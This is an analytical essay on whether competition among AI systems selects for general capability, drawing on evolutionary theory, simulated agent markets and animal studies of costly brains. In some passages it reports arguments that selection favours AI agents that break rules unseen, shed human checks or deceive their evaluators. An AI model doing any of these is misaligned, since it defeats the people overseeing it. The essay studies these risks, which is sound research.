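# Does Open Competition Among AI Systems Select for Greater General Capability?

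## The claim that competition makes AI more capable

AI systems compete in several ways. Companies sell rival models, customers switch between them, developers imitate the most successful recent designs, and software agents built on those models have begun to trade assets and deal with one another directly. Many people who write about the long-run future of AI expect this rivalry to intensify and no single system to end up in charge. They also tend to assume that competition will keep improving the systems, because weaker ones lose, stronger ones multiply, and the next round starts from a higher level.

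The strong version of that assumption, the ratchet claim, is that open competition among AI systems reliably raises their general capability and does not let it fall back, just as a ratchet turns only one way. If the claim is true, anyone forecasting a world of competing AIs can assume they will be clever and versatile, and reason from there about the dangers. If it is false, competition might instead fill the world with systems that are cheap, narrow or merely good enough.

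### Terms

A system's capability is the range of tasks it can complete to some standard when run properly. General capability is the ability to perform well across many kinds of task, including new ones. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was highly capable at chess but had almost no general capability, because it could do nothing else.

Selection is the process by which some variants come to make up more of a population because people or machines copy, buy, keep or imitate them more than others. The idea comes from biology but does not require genes. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) lists the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for selection: individuals differ (variation), new individuals resemble the ones they came from (heredity), and some kinds multiply faster (differential propagation).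 Web browsers meet all three. Chrome displaced Internet Explorer, which Microsoft retired in 2022, and Internet Explorer's successor, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

Fitness is how fast a variant's share of the population grows. Suppose system A has 1,000 running copies and doubles every month, while system B has 10,000 and grows by 10% a month. A is fitter, although it starts with fewer copies, and after four months it outnumbers B by about 16,000 to 14,600. For AI, the relevant growth might be in copies, customers, funding or successors. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, measures this growth by the computing resources that people allocate to a program's descendants. The everyday sense of "fit", strong or healthy, is misleading here because a system can spread by being cheap or preinstalled. Whether capability raises fitness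 is a separate question.

Open competition is rivalry among many AI systems, or their makers, in which no single party decides which ones succeed. Writers on AI often call such a world multipolar and contrast it with a unipolar one, which has one dominant system or authority. The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* treats the two as ends of a spectrum, with arrangements such as a handful of national AI projects in between. Competition can also occur without selection. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that competitors may be under pressure even when none of them can adapt, in which case they do not evolve.

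### Models, agents and firms

Talk of "AIs competing" conflates at least three kinds of competitor. A model is a trained network, such as the one behind a chatbot. An agent is a model plus the instructions, tools and memory it uses to do a task. A firm trains models, sells access to them, or builds agents on models rented from others. Selection can act on any one of these without acting on the others.

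Pilgrim and colleagues put twenty agents into a simulated market for arithmetic answers. All ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before it sees a task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer it submitted. One version of the market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit for each token (roughly, each fragment of a word) that the agent wrote. Nobody told the agents these rules. The experimenters replaced bankrupt agents with new ones that ran on reworded copies of the most profitable survivors' prompts. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined errors and fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for tokens.

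Competition made the agents more capable in one market but not in the other, and the model they ran on did not change. This difference between agents and models matters outside the laboratory because, as Hammond and colleagues expect, a small number of similar models may come to power a great many agents. A market could then hold millions of competing agents with very little variation among their models. Firms are a third level, since a firm may win through its sales force or data centers while its model is only average. Evidence of selection among agents, models or firms therefore does not by itself show selection at the other two levels.

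### Who relies on the claim

The best-known evolutionary argument about AI comes from Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, who published it alone in 2023 and then condensed it with co-authors in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). In his account, competition among companies and militaries drives AI's evolution. Organizations that hand more of their work to AI outcompete those that don't, so the others either do the same or shrink. Human checks take time, so competitors drop them. An agent willing to break a rule when nobody will notice has more options than one that never breaks it, so it tends to do better. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will be selfish in a technical sense, meaning that they will behave in ways that spread their own kind at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

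That conclusion is about disposition. Hendrycks also expects AIs to surpass people in every domain, but mainly because computer hardware is fast, software is easy to copy and AI has progressed quickly in recent years. Selection is a secondary reason. He expects firms with less capable designs to copy more capable ones, and agents that are more accurate, efficient or adaptable to spread. His argument does not require every system to become general. He expects individuals, armies and corporations to tune systems to their own needs, and thinks that groups of specialists can be fitter than groups with less variety. The *Overview* connects disposition to ability once, where it calls an AI selfish if it helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs.

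The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered worlds with many competing AIs in a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, Bostrom suggests that artificial minds may eventually outsource many parts of their thinking. One could take this as a forecast that the economy as a whole will become more capable while individual minds become narrower. Bostrom also warns that evolution does not imply progress, and that good things which evolved in the past may not survive selection under new conditions. He is mainly worried about value here (for instance, the minds that earn the most might have no conscious experience), but the warning fits poorly with the idea that competition only adds capabilities.

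*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, by Assadi, draws on Bostrom to describe an "evolutionary future" that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. In such a future, digital minds get better at their jobs, perhaps through greater focus or more commitment to work. They may also lose structures that no longer serve a purpose, as whales lost their feet. Getting better at a job doesn't necessarily mean becoming more generally capable, and minds that lose structures could lose some abilities too.

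Hammond and colleagues come closest to making the ratchet claim. Their report for the Cooperative AI Foundation has a section on selection pressures that separates undesirable dispositions, such as vengefulness and deceit, from undesirable capabilities. On capabilities, they argue that interacting agents will exploit one another's weaknesses, forcing each to fix its own and acquire new skills. This in turn makes the problem harder for the others. They write that if this process were released into the world, it could run unchecked and yield agents with "greater and greater capabilities for ends we do not understand". They claim only that competition itself can drive ability upward without an obvious stopping point, and their examples come from games and simulations.

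Some warnings about AI evolution depend little on AI becoming more capable. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue that evolvable AI "might pose risks long before" it reaches human-level intelligence (quoted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, 2026). Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) answers a critic who accepts the danger but thinks they have overstated how close it is, and the question remains in dispute. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* welcomes a future with many AIs and describes one version, Comprehensive AI Services, in which specialized systems together cover most of what people do and nobody builds a single general superintelligence.

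### The argument in five premises

What a full argument for the ratchet claim would need is easier to see with the steps laid out.

1. AI systems vary, and some succeed more than others.
2. The more capable ones succeed more.
3. The benefit of further capability keeps exceeding its cost.
4. The benefit goes to general capability, not to skill at one kind of task.
5. Later systems keep the gains of earlier ones.

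The argument needs each of its steps. If success had no connection with capability, the population would change without becoming more capable. If further capability stopped helping systems succeed, capability would rise for a while and then level off. If narrow skill helped as much as general skill, the result would be many excellent specialists. If gains did not persist, progress in one period could disappear in the next.

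Experiments already provide support for variation and unequal success, and the variation can be very small. All the founding agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' market ran on rewordings of one two-sentence prompt. Even so, in eight of the ten runs of the market that charged for tokens, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder. That happened in none of the ten control runs, where the experimenters removed agents at random and at about the same rate. Hammond and colleagues observe that, in the wider world, the choices of developers, consumers and regulators affect which models people use, copy or ban.

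The simplest reason more capable systems should do better is that people pay for AI to get things done, so a system that does more, or fails less often, is worth more to them. Another argument is that a more capable system can do everything a less capable one can, and more, so it should never do worse, costs aside. The market that fined errors is a small example. Its agents ended at 94% accuracy, compared with 67% in the control group, though no one had asked for accuracy in the prompts.

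Let *b*(*c*) be the extra success that a small improvement brings to a system at capability level *c*, and let *k*(*c*) be the success the system gives up to make that improvement. The third premise is that *b*(*c*) is greater than *k*(*c*) at every level the competitors reach. If the two became equal at some level *c*\*, and *k*(*c*) were greater at every level above it, competition would raise systems to *c*\* and hold them there.

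The argument that this never happens, or not for a very long time, starts from how cheap software is to copy. A developer pays for training once and, as Hammond and colleagues note, can spread the expense over millions of instances. A $100 million training run that went on to serve a billion tasks would add ten cents to each. Competition also affects the benefits of capability, because the amount of skill that is useful in a contest depends on the opponent, and players have to keep improving as their opponents do. Hammond and colleagues cite a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which learning agents came to use tools and coordinate with one another. They also describe self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself, as critical to the success of the Go program AlphaGo. Competitors can't easily opt out, since an advantage can become compulsory once a rival has it, even if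 it has serious drawbacks. Assadi's historical example is farming, which left early farmers worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers but supported larger populations, which tended to win the fights over land.

The history of game-playing programs offers some evidence that competition favors generality. AlphaZero, a program from the 2010s, started with only the rules and mastered both chess and Go by playing itself. It could easily have beaten Deep Blue at chess, the only game Deep Blue could play. Economic incentives also seem to favor generality. The leading approach in AI is the foundation model, a large network that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many uses. These models are very expensive to make, so it helps to sell them in as many markets as possible. A system that can handle new tasks also keeps its customers when their needs change.

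The last premise draws on a difference between software and animals. An animal's learned skills die with it unless it teaches them to others, but a trained model is a file that its owner can store, copy exactly and return to if a successor turns out worse. Assadi makes this point about the goals of future AI systems, which need not age and which people could reset to an earlier state, and it also applies to their skills. A statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, on the work of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, adds that evolvable AI will be able to pass on traits it has acquired and to improve by design without relying on lucky mutations. Harris has a related mathematical result, though it concerns fitness rather than capability. If fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, fitness converges on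 the highest value within reach.

### What "reliably" adds

Competition has raised capability in some cases, as Go programs show. But the designers of those programs chose a contest that only skill can win, and they decided what counted as winning. The ratchet claim is harder to grant because it says that competition reliably raises general capability, even when nobody has arranged it to do so. On this claim, capability goes up and stays up over long periods, across most of the forms such competition might take.

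The claim is demanding because all five premises must be true at once and stay true. Someone who gives each premise an independent 90% chance should give the whole argument about 59%; at 80% each, the figure is 33%. The premises are probably not independent, though. If capability is highly rewarded, general capability is likely to be well rewarded too, which would raise the overall probability. The premise about cost and benefit would lower it, because that premise has to be true again at each new level of capability.

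"Reliably" also affects what would count as evidence against the claim. Refuting it would require a common and recognizable type of competition in which capability regularly stalls, narrows or declines, not just one market in which systems stopped improving.

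## Why success in selection and capability can come apart

The premise that more capable systems succeed more, which sounds the safest of the five, depends on how capability and success are related in a particular population. Evolutionary theory can express this relationship exactly.

### The Price equation

George Price (1970) published a short formula for how selection changes the average of a trait. He meant it for genes, but he also illustrated it with a course of study. If students' chances of passing vary with their IQ, and nobody's IQ changes during the course, the formula gives the difference in average IQ between the students who enter and those who pass.

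Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives the general version by comparing a population with its descendants. Let *z* be the trait of interest, such as a system's success rate. Let *w* be a system's fitness, counted here as the number of copies or successors it has in the next round, and let *W* be the average of *w* over the whole population. Then:

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*W*

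The first term is the effect of selection. Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is calculated by multiplying each system's difference from the average fitness by its difference from the average trait, then averaging the results. The covariance is positive if systems with more of the trait tend to leave more successors, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if there is no such tendency. Dividing by *W* makes fitness relative, which matters because a system that doubles every month has no advantage if all the others double too.

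The second term, E(*w*Δ*z*), measures change during transmission. Δ*z* is the difference between a system and its own successors, and the term averages that difference, giving more weight to systems with more successors. It includes every change not due to selection, from copying errors to a developer's deliberate improvements.

Gardner (2020) explains in *Price's equation made clear* that the covariance between fitness and a trait equals a slope multiplied by a variance. The slope is that of the straight line that best fits fitness against the trait, and the variance measures how much the trait differs across the population. So selection can fail to raise capability either because the competitors are all equally capable or because the slope is zero or negative. The premise that more capable systems succeed more means that this slope is positive.

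The equation is true by definition, and some biologists criticize it for that. Gardner reports that they compare it to a footballer who, when asked how his team will win, says it will score more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. Both points apply to AI competition. Nobody can deduce from the equation that capable systems will spread, but it does show what one would have to measure. It also covers only one step and, as Frank notes, doesn't contain enough information to follow a population through many rounds without further assumptions, so a positive slope today doesn't guarantee one next year.

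### When the better system loses

Suppose a general AI system and a narrow one compete for the same tasks. The general system succeeds on 99% of them and costs 0.20 per task. The narrow system succeeds on 90% and costs 0.02. Each success pays 1 and each failure pays nothing. (These figures are illustrative.) The general system's net return is 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79 per task, and the narrow system's is 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88.

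Suppose the owners reinvest what they earn, so that each system's share of the next round is proportional to its current share times its net return. If the two systems start with equal shares, the general system's share drops to 0.79/(0.79 + 0.88), or about 47%, and the average success rate falls from 0.945 to about 0.943.

The Price equation gives the same answer. Each system's fitness differs from the average of 0.835 by 0.045, and its success rate differs from the average of 0.945 by the same amount in the opposite direction. The covariance is therefore −0.045 × 0.045, or about −0.0020. Dividing by the average fitness of 0.835 gives a change in the average success rate of about −0.0024. This change is tiny for one round, but after 20 rounds the general system has about 10% of the market and the average success rate has fallen to about 0.909.

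The general system is more skilled than the narrow one by any test, but it loses because it costs 18 more per hundred tasks and brings in only 9 more.

Development can hide selection against capability. Suppose the next version of each system has a success rate half a percentage point higher than the last. The transmission term is then +0.005, and the average success rate rises by about 0.0026 in the first round even though selection still works against the more capable system. So a rising average does not show that competition favors capability. Developers may be improving every product enough to outweigh the effect of customers moving to the cheap one.

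The outcome changes if failures do damage. Let each failure cost *L* on top of the lost payment, as when an agent pays the wrong supplier or deletes a customer's files. The general system now does better if:

0.99 − 0.01*L* − 0.20 > 0.90 − 0.10*L* − 0.02

Collecting terms gives:

0.09(1 + *L*) > 0.18

The general system wins when *L* is greater than 1, meaning that a failure does more damage than a success earns. At *L* = 5, the general system returns 0.74 and the narrow system returns 0.38, and in one round the general system's market share grows from half to about two-thirds. Above *L* = 8.8, the narrow system loses money on the average task.

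The left side of that inequality is the number of extra successes per task, 0.09, times the value of each, 1 + *L*, which is the payment gained plus the damage avoided. The right side is the extra cost. In general, competition favors extra capability only if the value of the extra successes exceeds the extra cost. For an animal, the equivalent of this cost is largely the energy that a brain uses.

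The rule explains why Pilgrim and colleagues' two simulated markets had opposite results. Only the market with fines made a right answer worth more than a wrong one. In the market that charged for tokens, spending more of them to get an answer right added costs without increasing earnings.

Cheaper computing helps the general system, as a defender of the ratchet claim could point out. If both running costs in the example halved, the extra cost would be 0.09 and the two systems would tie even with *L* at zero. Any further fall would put the general system ahead. But the next improvement would also have to be worth its extra cost. If a system already succeeds on 99% of its tasks, a perfect successor could add at most 0.01(1 + *L*) per task. On a fixed set of tasks, the benefit of further capability shrinks as systems approach perfection. It stays large only if the tasks keep getting harder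 or the failures keep getting more expensive.

### Fisher's theorem and how mutation breaks it

People who expect evolution to produce steady improvement are sometimes thinking of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. Harris derives a simple version by using fitness as the trait in the Price equation. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, which is never negative. If offspring are exactly like their parents, the transmission term is zero, and average fitness rises each round by the variance in fitness divided by average fitness. It stops rising when only the fittest of the original types are left.

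In the example with no damage from failures, average fitness rises in the first round from 0.835 to about 0.837, as the theorem requires, but the average success rate falls by the same amount. The two amounts match only because the gap in returns happens to equal the gap in success rates.

Even fitness need not rise over time. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argued that for forty years readers had mistakenly taken Fisher's theorem to describe the total change in average fitness, when Fisher meant only the part due to natural selection. Selection always makes a species better suited to "the conditions that existed an instant earlier". Those conditions then change, partly because the species itself has changed, and Price concluded that average fitness is about as likely to fall as to rise.

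Fisher recognized that other changes can offset the gain from selection. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020) revisits a neglected formula in which Fisher started with that gain and subtracted one amount for a worsening environment and another for crowding. Grafen still thinks the theorem is important because it isolates what selection contributes, though some mathematical geneticists remain unconvinced. In a market, a rival's new product worsens a company's environment, so the company can improve its system every month and see its share stay flat.

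Mutation causes a separate problem because most mutations that affect fitness reduce it. The transmission term is therefore usually negative, and a population settles where the gains from selection balance the losses from mutation. If mutations are frequent enough, the type that copies itself fastest can lose. Suppose type A makes three copies of itself per round but errors ruin half of them, while type B makes two copies and errors ruin a tenth. A leaves 1.5 working copies on average and B leaves 1.8, so B takes over. If both error rates were a fifth as high, A would leave 2.7 and B 1.96, so A would take over.

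Biologists call B's victory "survival of the flattest". The name comes from picturing genotypes as points on a landscape, where similar genotypes are close together and height represents fitness. A is on a tall, narrow peak, where any small genetic change greatly reduces fitness. B is on a low plateau, where small changes have little effect.

At least two kinds of experiment have shown this effect. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), researchers evolved 40 pairs of populations of self-copying computer programs. Both populations in a pair had the same ancestor and environment, but one had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the program that came to dominate at the lower rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the one that came to dominate at the higher rate. The researchers then made the two dominant programs from each of these pairs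 compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12, the slower program won once the rate was high enough.

Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, ran a similar experiment with two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus. One contained the fastest-growing individuals along with a long tail of slow-growing ones. Most members of the other grew at middling rates. The first population won in ordinary conditions. When the researchers added a chemical that causes mutations, its advantage shrank as the dose increased, and above about 30 micrograms per milliliter the second population won. The researchers estimated that the average harmful mutation did about seven times as much damage in the first population as in the second.

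*Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* reports a sign of the same thing in small neural networks that copy themselves with errors. As the networks evolved, lethal mutations became rarer, and neutral or slightly harmful ones became more common.

The phrase "survival of the flattest" can mislead, because it suggests that the fittest lost. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* objects to it for this reason and treats robustness to mutation as a component of fitness, alongside copying speed. That seems right, but it means that copying speed, the obvious measure of performance in these cases, can miss much of what decides the outcome.

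Copying errors pose little risk to a stored model, but modifications can cause failures. People retrain models and rewrite agents' instructions, so a highly capable design that usually breaks when modified could lose to a less capable one that keeps working.

### Harris's model of AIs that design their successors

Harris asks what happens when AI systems design their own successors. A DNA mutation is usually small, random and roughly reversible, but an AI might deliberately produce a successor that barely resembles it. Harris therefore replaces the landscape with an infinite tree. The starting program is the root, each program's possible successors are branches, and no path leads back to an earlier program.

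How the population moves through the tree depends on the probability that each program proposes each possible successor, and on each program's fitness. The probabilities follow from the program itself, so people do not control them. People do control fitness, because they allocate computing resources according to measured performance at some task or their own judgment of the system.

Fitness in the current round poorly predicts which lineage wins in such a tree. Suppose two programs' lineages start at the same size. One grows by 50% in the first round and then stays constant. The other shrinks by 20% in the first round and then grows by 20% in every later round. The second lineage overtakes the first in the fifth round and eventually makes up almost the whole population.

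Harris captures this with the lineage exponent, which is a lineage's average growth factor per round over the very long run. It is 1 for the first lineage in the example and 1.2 for the second. If *Z*(*s*) is the total quantity of descendants that one unit of a program has after *s* rounds, the lineage exponent is the limit of the *s*-th root of *Z*(*s*) as *s* grows, if that limit exists. The Price equation can't supply this number. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) points out that the equation tracks only averages over a single step, while long-run success depends on the full distribution of types.

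A program's exponent is at least as high as any of its descendants', because it already reflects the best that any branch below it can do. Where all the exponents exist, evolution in the model winnows out any branch whose exponent is below the root's. Such a branch may do well for a while, but its share of the population goes to zero.

None of this ensures that fitness rises. Harris's counterexample is a tree with a single path, where each program designs exactly one successor, less fit than itself. Selection has no alternatives to act on, so fitness can fall to zero. Harris acknowledges that it may seem strange for an intelligent system to design worse successors, but adds that a temporary loss of fitness might be a necessary step toward later success.

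A mild safeguard is to require that every program have at least some fixed probability η (eta) of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. Harris proves that the population's long-run growth factor is then at least η times the highest fitness of any reachable program. If η is 10% and the highest fitness is 2, this guarantees a growth factor of only 0.2, and average fitness may keep rising and falling forever.

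The stronger condition is locking, where η is now the minimum chance that a program produces a locked copy of itself, which can only produce more identical copies. If fitness has an upper limit, nearly all of the population then ends up close to the highest reachable fitness. Once a very fit program appears, its locked copies always multiply at that program's rate. Less fit programs multiply more slowly, and fit programs that are not locked keep losing a fraction η of their successors to the locked group. In the long run, almost the entire population consists of locked copies, which no longer redesign themselves.

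This is the closest thing to a proof of the ratchet claim, but it is about fitness rather than capability. Locking preserves whatever was multiplying fastest, so if the fittest reachable program is the narrow system from the earlier example, narrow systems will take over and remain dominant. The upper limit also matters because without it, programs with very low fitness can repeatedly make up a large share of the population, even while a few others keep getting fitter. Locked copies in Harris's sense must also keep receiving resources and multiplying, so a file in an archive does not count as one.

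Harris also considers the case where deception increases fitness. Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real usefulness and one from fooling its evaluators. Suppose also that programs pass on the two traits independently, so a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. Any reachable level of usefulness can then occur with any reachable level of deception, and the fittest program has the maximum of both. Given locking and an upper limit on fitness, the population converges on that program. If usefulness can contribute at most 0.8 and deception at most 0.3, the most useful honest program has fitness 0.8 and the fittest deceptive program has 1.1, so the ratio of the first to the second falls by about 27% each round.

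Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgment. Systems might still cheat the tests, but selection would no longer specifically favor systems that deceive people.

The result assumes that deceiving evaluators does not use up effort that would otherwise go into the work. If it did, the two maxima might not be reachable together, and selection would produce a compromise. The result also shows only that capability's contribution to fitness rises to its maximum, which is a weaker claim than that capability itself does. The two claims are equivalent only if more capable programs always receive more resources, which is the premise in question.

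Harris calls the model extremely simplified. Its programs do not communicate, form coalitions or respond to what people do, and they cannot change how they design successors in response to the rest of the population. Two lineages also cannot merge their code or borrow parts from each other, as human developers routinely do. Perhaps the most important simplification for the ratchet claim is that a program's fitness depends only on the program itself, not on its rivals. This excludes the shifting standard of fitness that Price described, as well as arms races, which are the main reason Hammond and colleagues give for expecting competition to raise capability.

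## What learning and large brains cost animals

Extra capability spreads only if its benefits outweigh its burden. Biologists have measured much of that burden in animals, which must grow and feed the tissue they learn with even when they aren't learning. Their measurements show how large the burden can be and how much it varies.

### Why brains are expensive

An adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20 to 25% of a resting person's energy, according to *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates* (Heldstab, Isler and colleagues, 2022). *Brains and guts in human evolution* (Aiello) gives a lower figure of 16%, or 14.6 watts, which is still about 300 kilocalories a day. The brain of an average mammal of human size would use about 3 watts. Electrical signaling, especially between nerve cells, uses much of the brain's energy. Young animals' brains use an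 even larger share of the body's energy than adults' do, sometimes over half of all the energy the animals consume.

Brain tissue uses about 22 times as much energy per kilogram as resting muscle, though the heart and kidneys use even more. The greater difficulty is that a hungry animal can't safely cut its brain's energy supply. Its body keeps supplying the brain during starvation because an interruption usually does lasting harm. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* calls this continued supply "brain sparing". Fuel made from body fat can meet only 60 to 70% of the brain's needs. An animal must therefore be able to fuel its brain even in the worst weeks of the year. A company short of money, by contrast, can switch off half its servers and restart them later. Some shrews, stoats and moles do something similar, according to Nautilus' *The Virtue of Being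 Simple* (2026). Their brains shrink by up to 25% each autumn, which lowers their cognitive performance, and grow back in spring.

### Two accounts of how animals pay

Leslie Aiello, an anthropologist, and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive tissue hypothesis in 1995 to explain why a resting human uses no more energy than an average mammal of the same size, despite having a brain about a kilogram heavier. They argued that the gut, which also uses a lot of energy, had shrunk. Compared with a typical primate of human size, a human has 850 grams more brain and 781 grams less gut. The extra brain tissue uses about 9.5 watts, and the smaller gut saves almost exactly the same amount. Muscle uses so little energy that saving as much would mean replacing 19 kilograms of it, or 70% of the total, with tissue that used none.

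A small gut digests leaves and other tough food poorly, so trading gut size for brain size depends on a richer diet, such as fruit, seeds and meat. Aiello calls diet a "prime releaser" of brain growth, meaning that better food made larger brains possible but was not necessarily the reason they were useful. Cheaper computing may play the same role for AI.

Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik proposed a broader account, the expensive brain hypothesis, in *The Expensive Brain* (2009). An animal can meet the energy needs of a larger brain by using more energy overall, by using less on something else (digestion, movement, growth or reproduction), or by both. A smaller gut is therefore only one way to do it. Finding that large-brained animals have guts of normal size would be evidence against the expensive tissue hypothesis but not against the expensive brain hypothesis, because the animals might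 be eating more or breeding later.

Comparisons between species favor the broader account, the expensive brain hypothesis. Heldstab and colleagues report support for a trade-off between brain and gut in fish, frogs and toads, but little or none in birds and mammals. They also note that humans use up to 800 kilocalories a day more than other great apes, which is more than the human brain consumes. The hypothesis is so broad that it is hard to refute, though, because a biologist who finds no trade-off with one organ can always look for one elsewhere.

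### Flies bred for learning

Species differ in so many ways that it is hard to identify cause and effect by comparing them. In a breeding experiment, researchers select for a single trait and see what else changes.

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki, then at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, selected fruit flies for faster learning. They exposed the flies to pineapples and oranges laced with quinine, a bitter substance, and watched which ones later avoided similar fruit. They bred the fastest learners, tested the offspring and repeated the process. After 20 generations, Nautilus reports, the flies had become much better at making such associations, but their larvae lost out in competition with the larvae of slower learners.

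The larvae had this disadvantage whether or not they used their improved ability. Biologists call it a constitutive cost, which comes from having tissue that can learn, and distinguish it from the induced cost of forming and keeping each memory. Every fly bears the constitutive cost itself, whereas the copies of an AI model share the cost of training.

Burger, Kolss and colleagues found in *Learning ability and longevity* (2008) that flies bred for learning lived 15% shorter lives on average than unselected flies. They also tested flies from populations bred for long life. When young, these flies learned almost 40% less well than ordinary flies, although the difference disappeared with age. Because the trade-off appeared in both experiments, the first result is much less likely to have been an accident of one breeding program.

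A 15% shorter life may reduce fitness less than one would expect. The flies bred for learning laid only slightly fewer eggs late in life, and they developed as quickly and survived to adulthood as often as the others. If most wild flies die young, losing the last part of a long life would rarely matter. Being weaker competitors for food as larvae is probably a more serious disadvantage, since a larva that loses that competition may never breed.

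Burger and colleagues also argue more generally that learning is costly. Breeders can substantially improve learning in animals from fruit flies to rats, so natural selection had not made these species as good at learning as they could be. Another possible explanation is that better learning brings these animals little benefit in the wild.

### Guppies bred for brain size

Kotrschal and colleagues bred Trinidadian guppies for brain size. They started with three groups of 75 pairs. Since they could weigh a brain only after dissection, they let each pair breed, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. They bred the next generation from the offspring of the parents with the largest or smallest brains for their body length. After two generations, brains were 9% heavier in the large-brained lines than in the small-brained lines.

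The larger brains seem to have helped with learning. In one test the researchers trained fish to associate either two or four symbols with food, then removed the food and recorded which number they swam toward. Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones, but large-brained males did not. Suspecting that food was the wrong reward for males, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning*, put 36 males through a maze once a day for two weeks, with a female at the end. The two groups did equally well on the first day. Over the last three days, large-brained males took an average of 47 seconds to reach the female, and small-brained males took 86. The evidence that large-brained males learned at a faster rate is weaker, because it falls just short of statistical significance when the first day is left out.

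The large-brained lines also had smaller guts, by 8% in females and 20% in males, and produced fewer offspring. Aiello and Wheeler had predicted this trade-off, but the result did not explain how fish with smaller guts could get enough energy for larger brains. In *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015) tested whether large-brained fish ate more or extracted more energy from their food. They found no significant difference in either, but the feeding test was not very sensitive. Large-brained females ate about 25% more pellets per meal, but with only 12 tanks of fish the researchers could not distinguish this from chance.

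Large-brained female guppies did grow more slowly during their first ten weeks of life. Males showed no such effect, and at two years old the large-brained and small-brained fish were the same size. Part of the disadvantage for females was therefore a delay in growth, which could still be dangerous in the wild because guppies' survival and maturation depend heavily on size.

In *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015) found that large-brained males were more colorful and had longer tails, and that they were in better condition when they lived in all-male groups. Bright colors and long fins take resources to produce, so one might expect large-brained males to be less colorful and have shorter fins.

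### Mice that learned better without larger brains

Aiello welcomed the guppy work but said in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was "a bit concerned with extending the conclusion beyond guppies". She wanted to see similar research in mammals such as mice.

*Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities* (Goncerzewicz, Górkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) describes a later experiment that used mice bred for metabolic rate instead of brain size. It compared mice from lines bred for a high or low basal metabolic rate, the energy an animal uses at rest, with mice bred for a high maximum rate and with unselected mice. The mice with a high basal rate had larger guts, livers, hearts and kidneys, but their brains were not significantly larger.

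These mice nevertheless learned faster. The animals lived in automated cages, where they poked their noses into openings to reach bottles. When one bottle held sugar water, mice with a high resting rate learned to choose it sooner than the other mice did. Only they cut down their visits to a bottle of bitter quinine solution. All the lines drank similar amounts of sugar water and visited the corners of the cage about equally often, so thirst and general activity do not explain the result. In slices of brain tissue from the high-rate mice, connections between nerve cells also strengthened more after stimulation, a process many neuroscientists regard as a basis of memory.

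In a third test, mice with a low resting rate stopped freezing in fear sooner than the others after mild electric shocks in an unfamiliar cage. The researchers count this as worse performance, but the result is harder to interpret because these mice may have learned that the shocks had ended.

The experiment is evidence against the idea that better learning in mammals has to begin with a smaller gut. It fits the other option in the expensive brain hypothesis, that animals supply the brain's energy by eating more, because these mice ate more. Its main weakness is that it used only one line of mice for each extreme of resting metabolism. Two isolated lines can come to differ through random genetic drift, although the researchers calculated that the difference in nerve-cell plasticity was much larger than drift would produce.

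The mice also show why brain size is only a rough measure of cognition, since it does not measure how well a brain's cells are connected or how readily they change. Heldstab and colleagues consider size a reasonable proxy for cognitive performance across species, but it can fail for a particular ability or between closely related animals. For example, *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning* tested 96 female guppies on a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching. By then the lines differed by about 15% in brain size and 12% in number of neurons, but brain size did not predict which learning strategies the fish used. Two other biologists, Healy and Rowe, also disputed that the first guppy result showed larger brains to be better at learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended it in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*.

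### A cost that varies

Among these breeding experiments, the smallest cost appeared in parasitoid wasps, whose young feed on other insects. *What are the costs of learning?* compared wasps bred for fast learning with control lines and found no difference in lifespan, fat reserves or fecundity. The only sign of a cost appeared after the breeding program ended, when the wasps' learning ability gradually returned to its old level. It declined faster in lines where the experimenters had stopped selecting than in lines where they had only relaxed selection. Apparently, a cost too small to measure directly was enough to reverse the gain once selection stopped.

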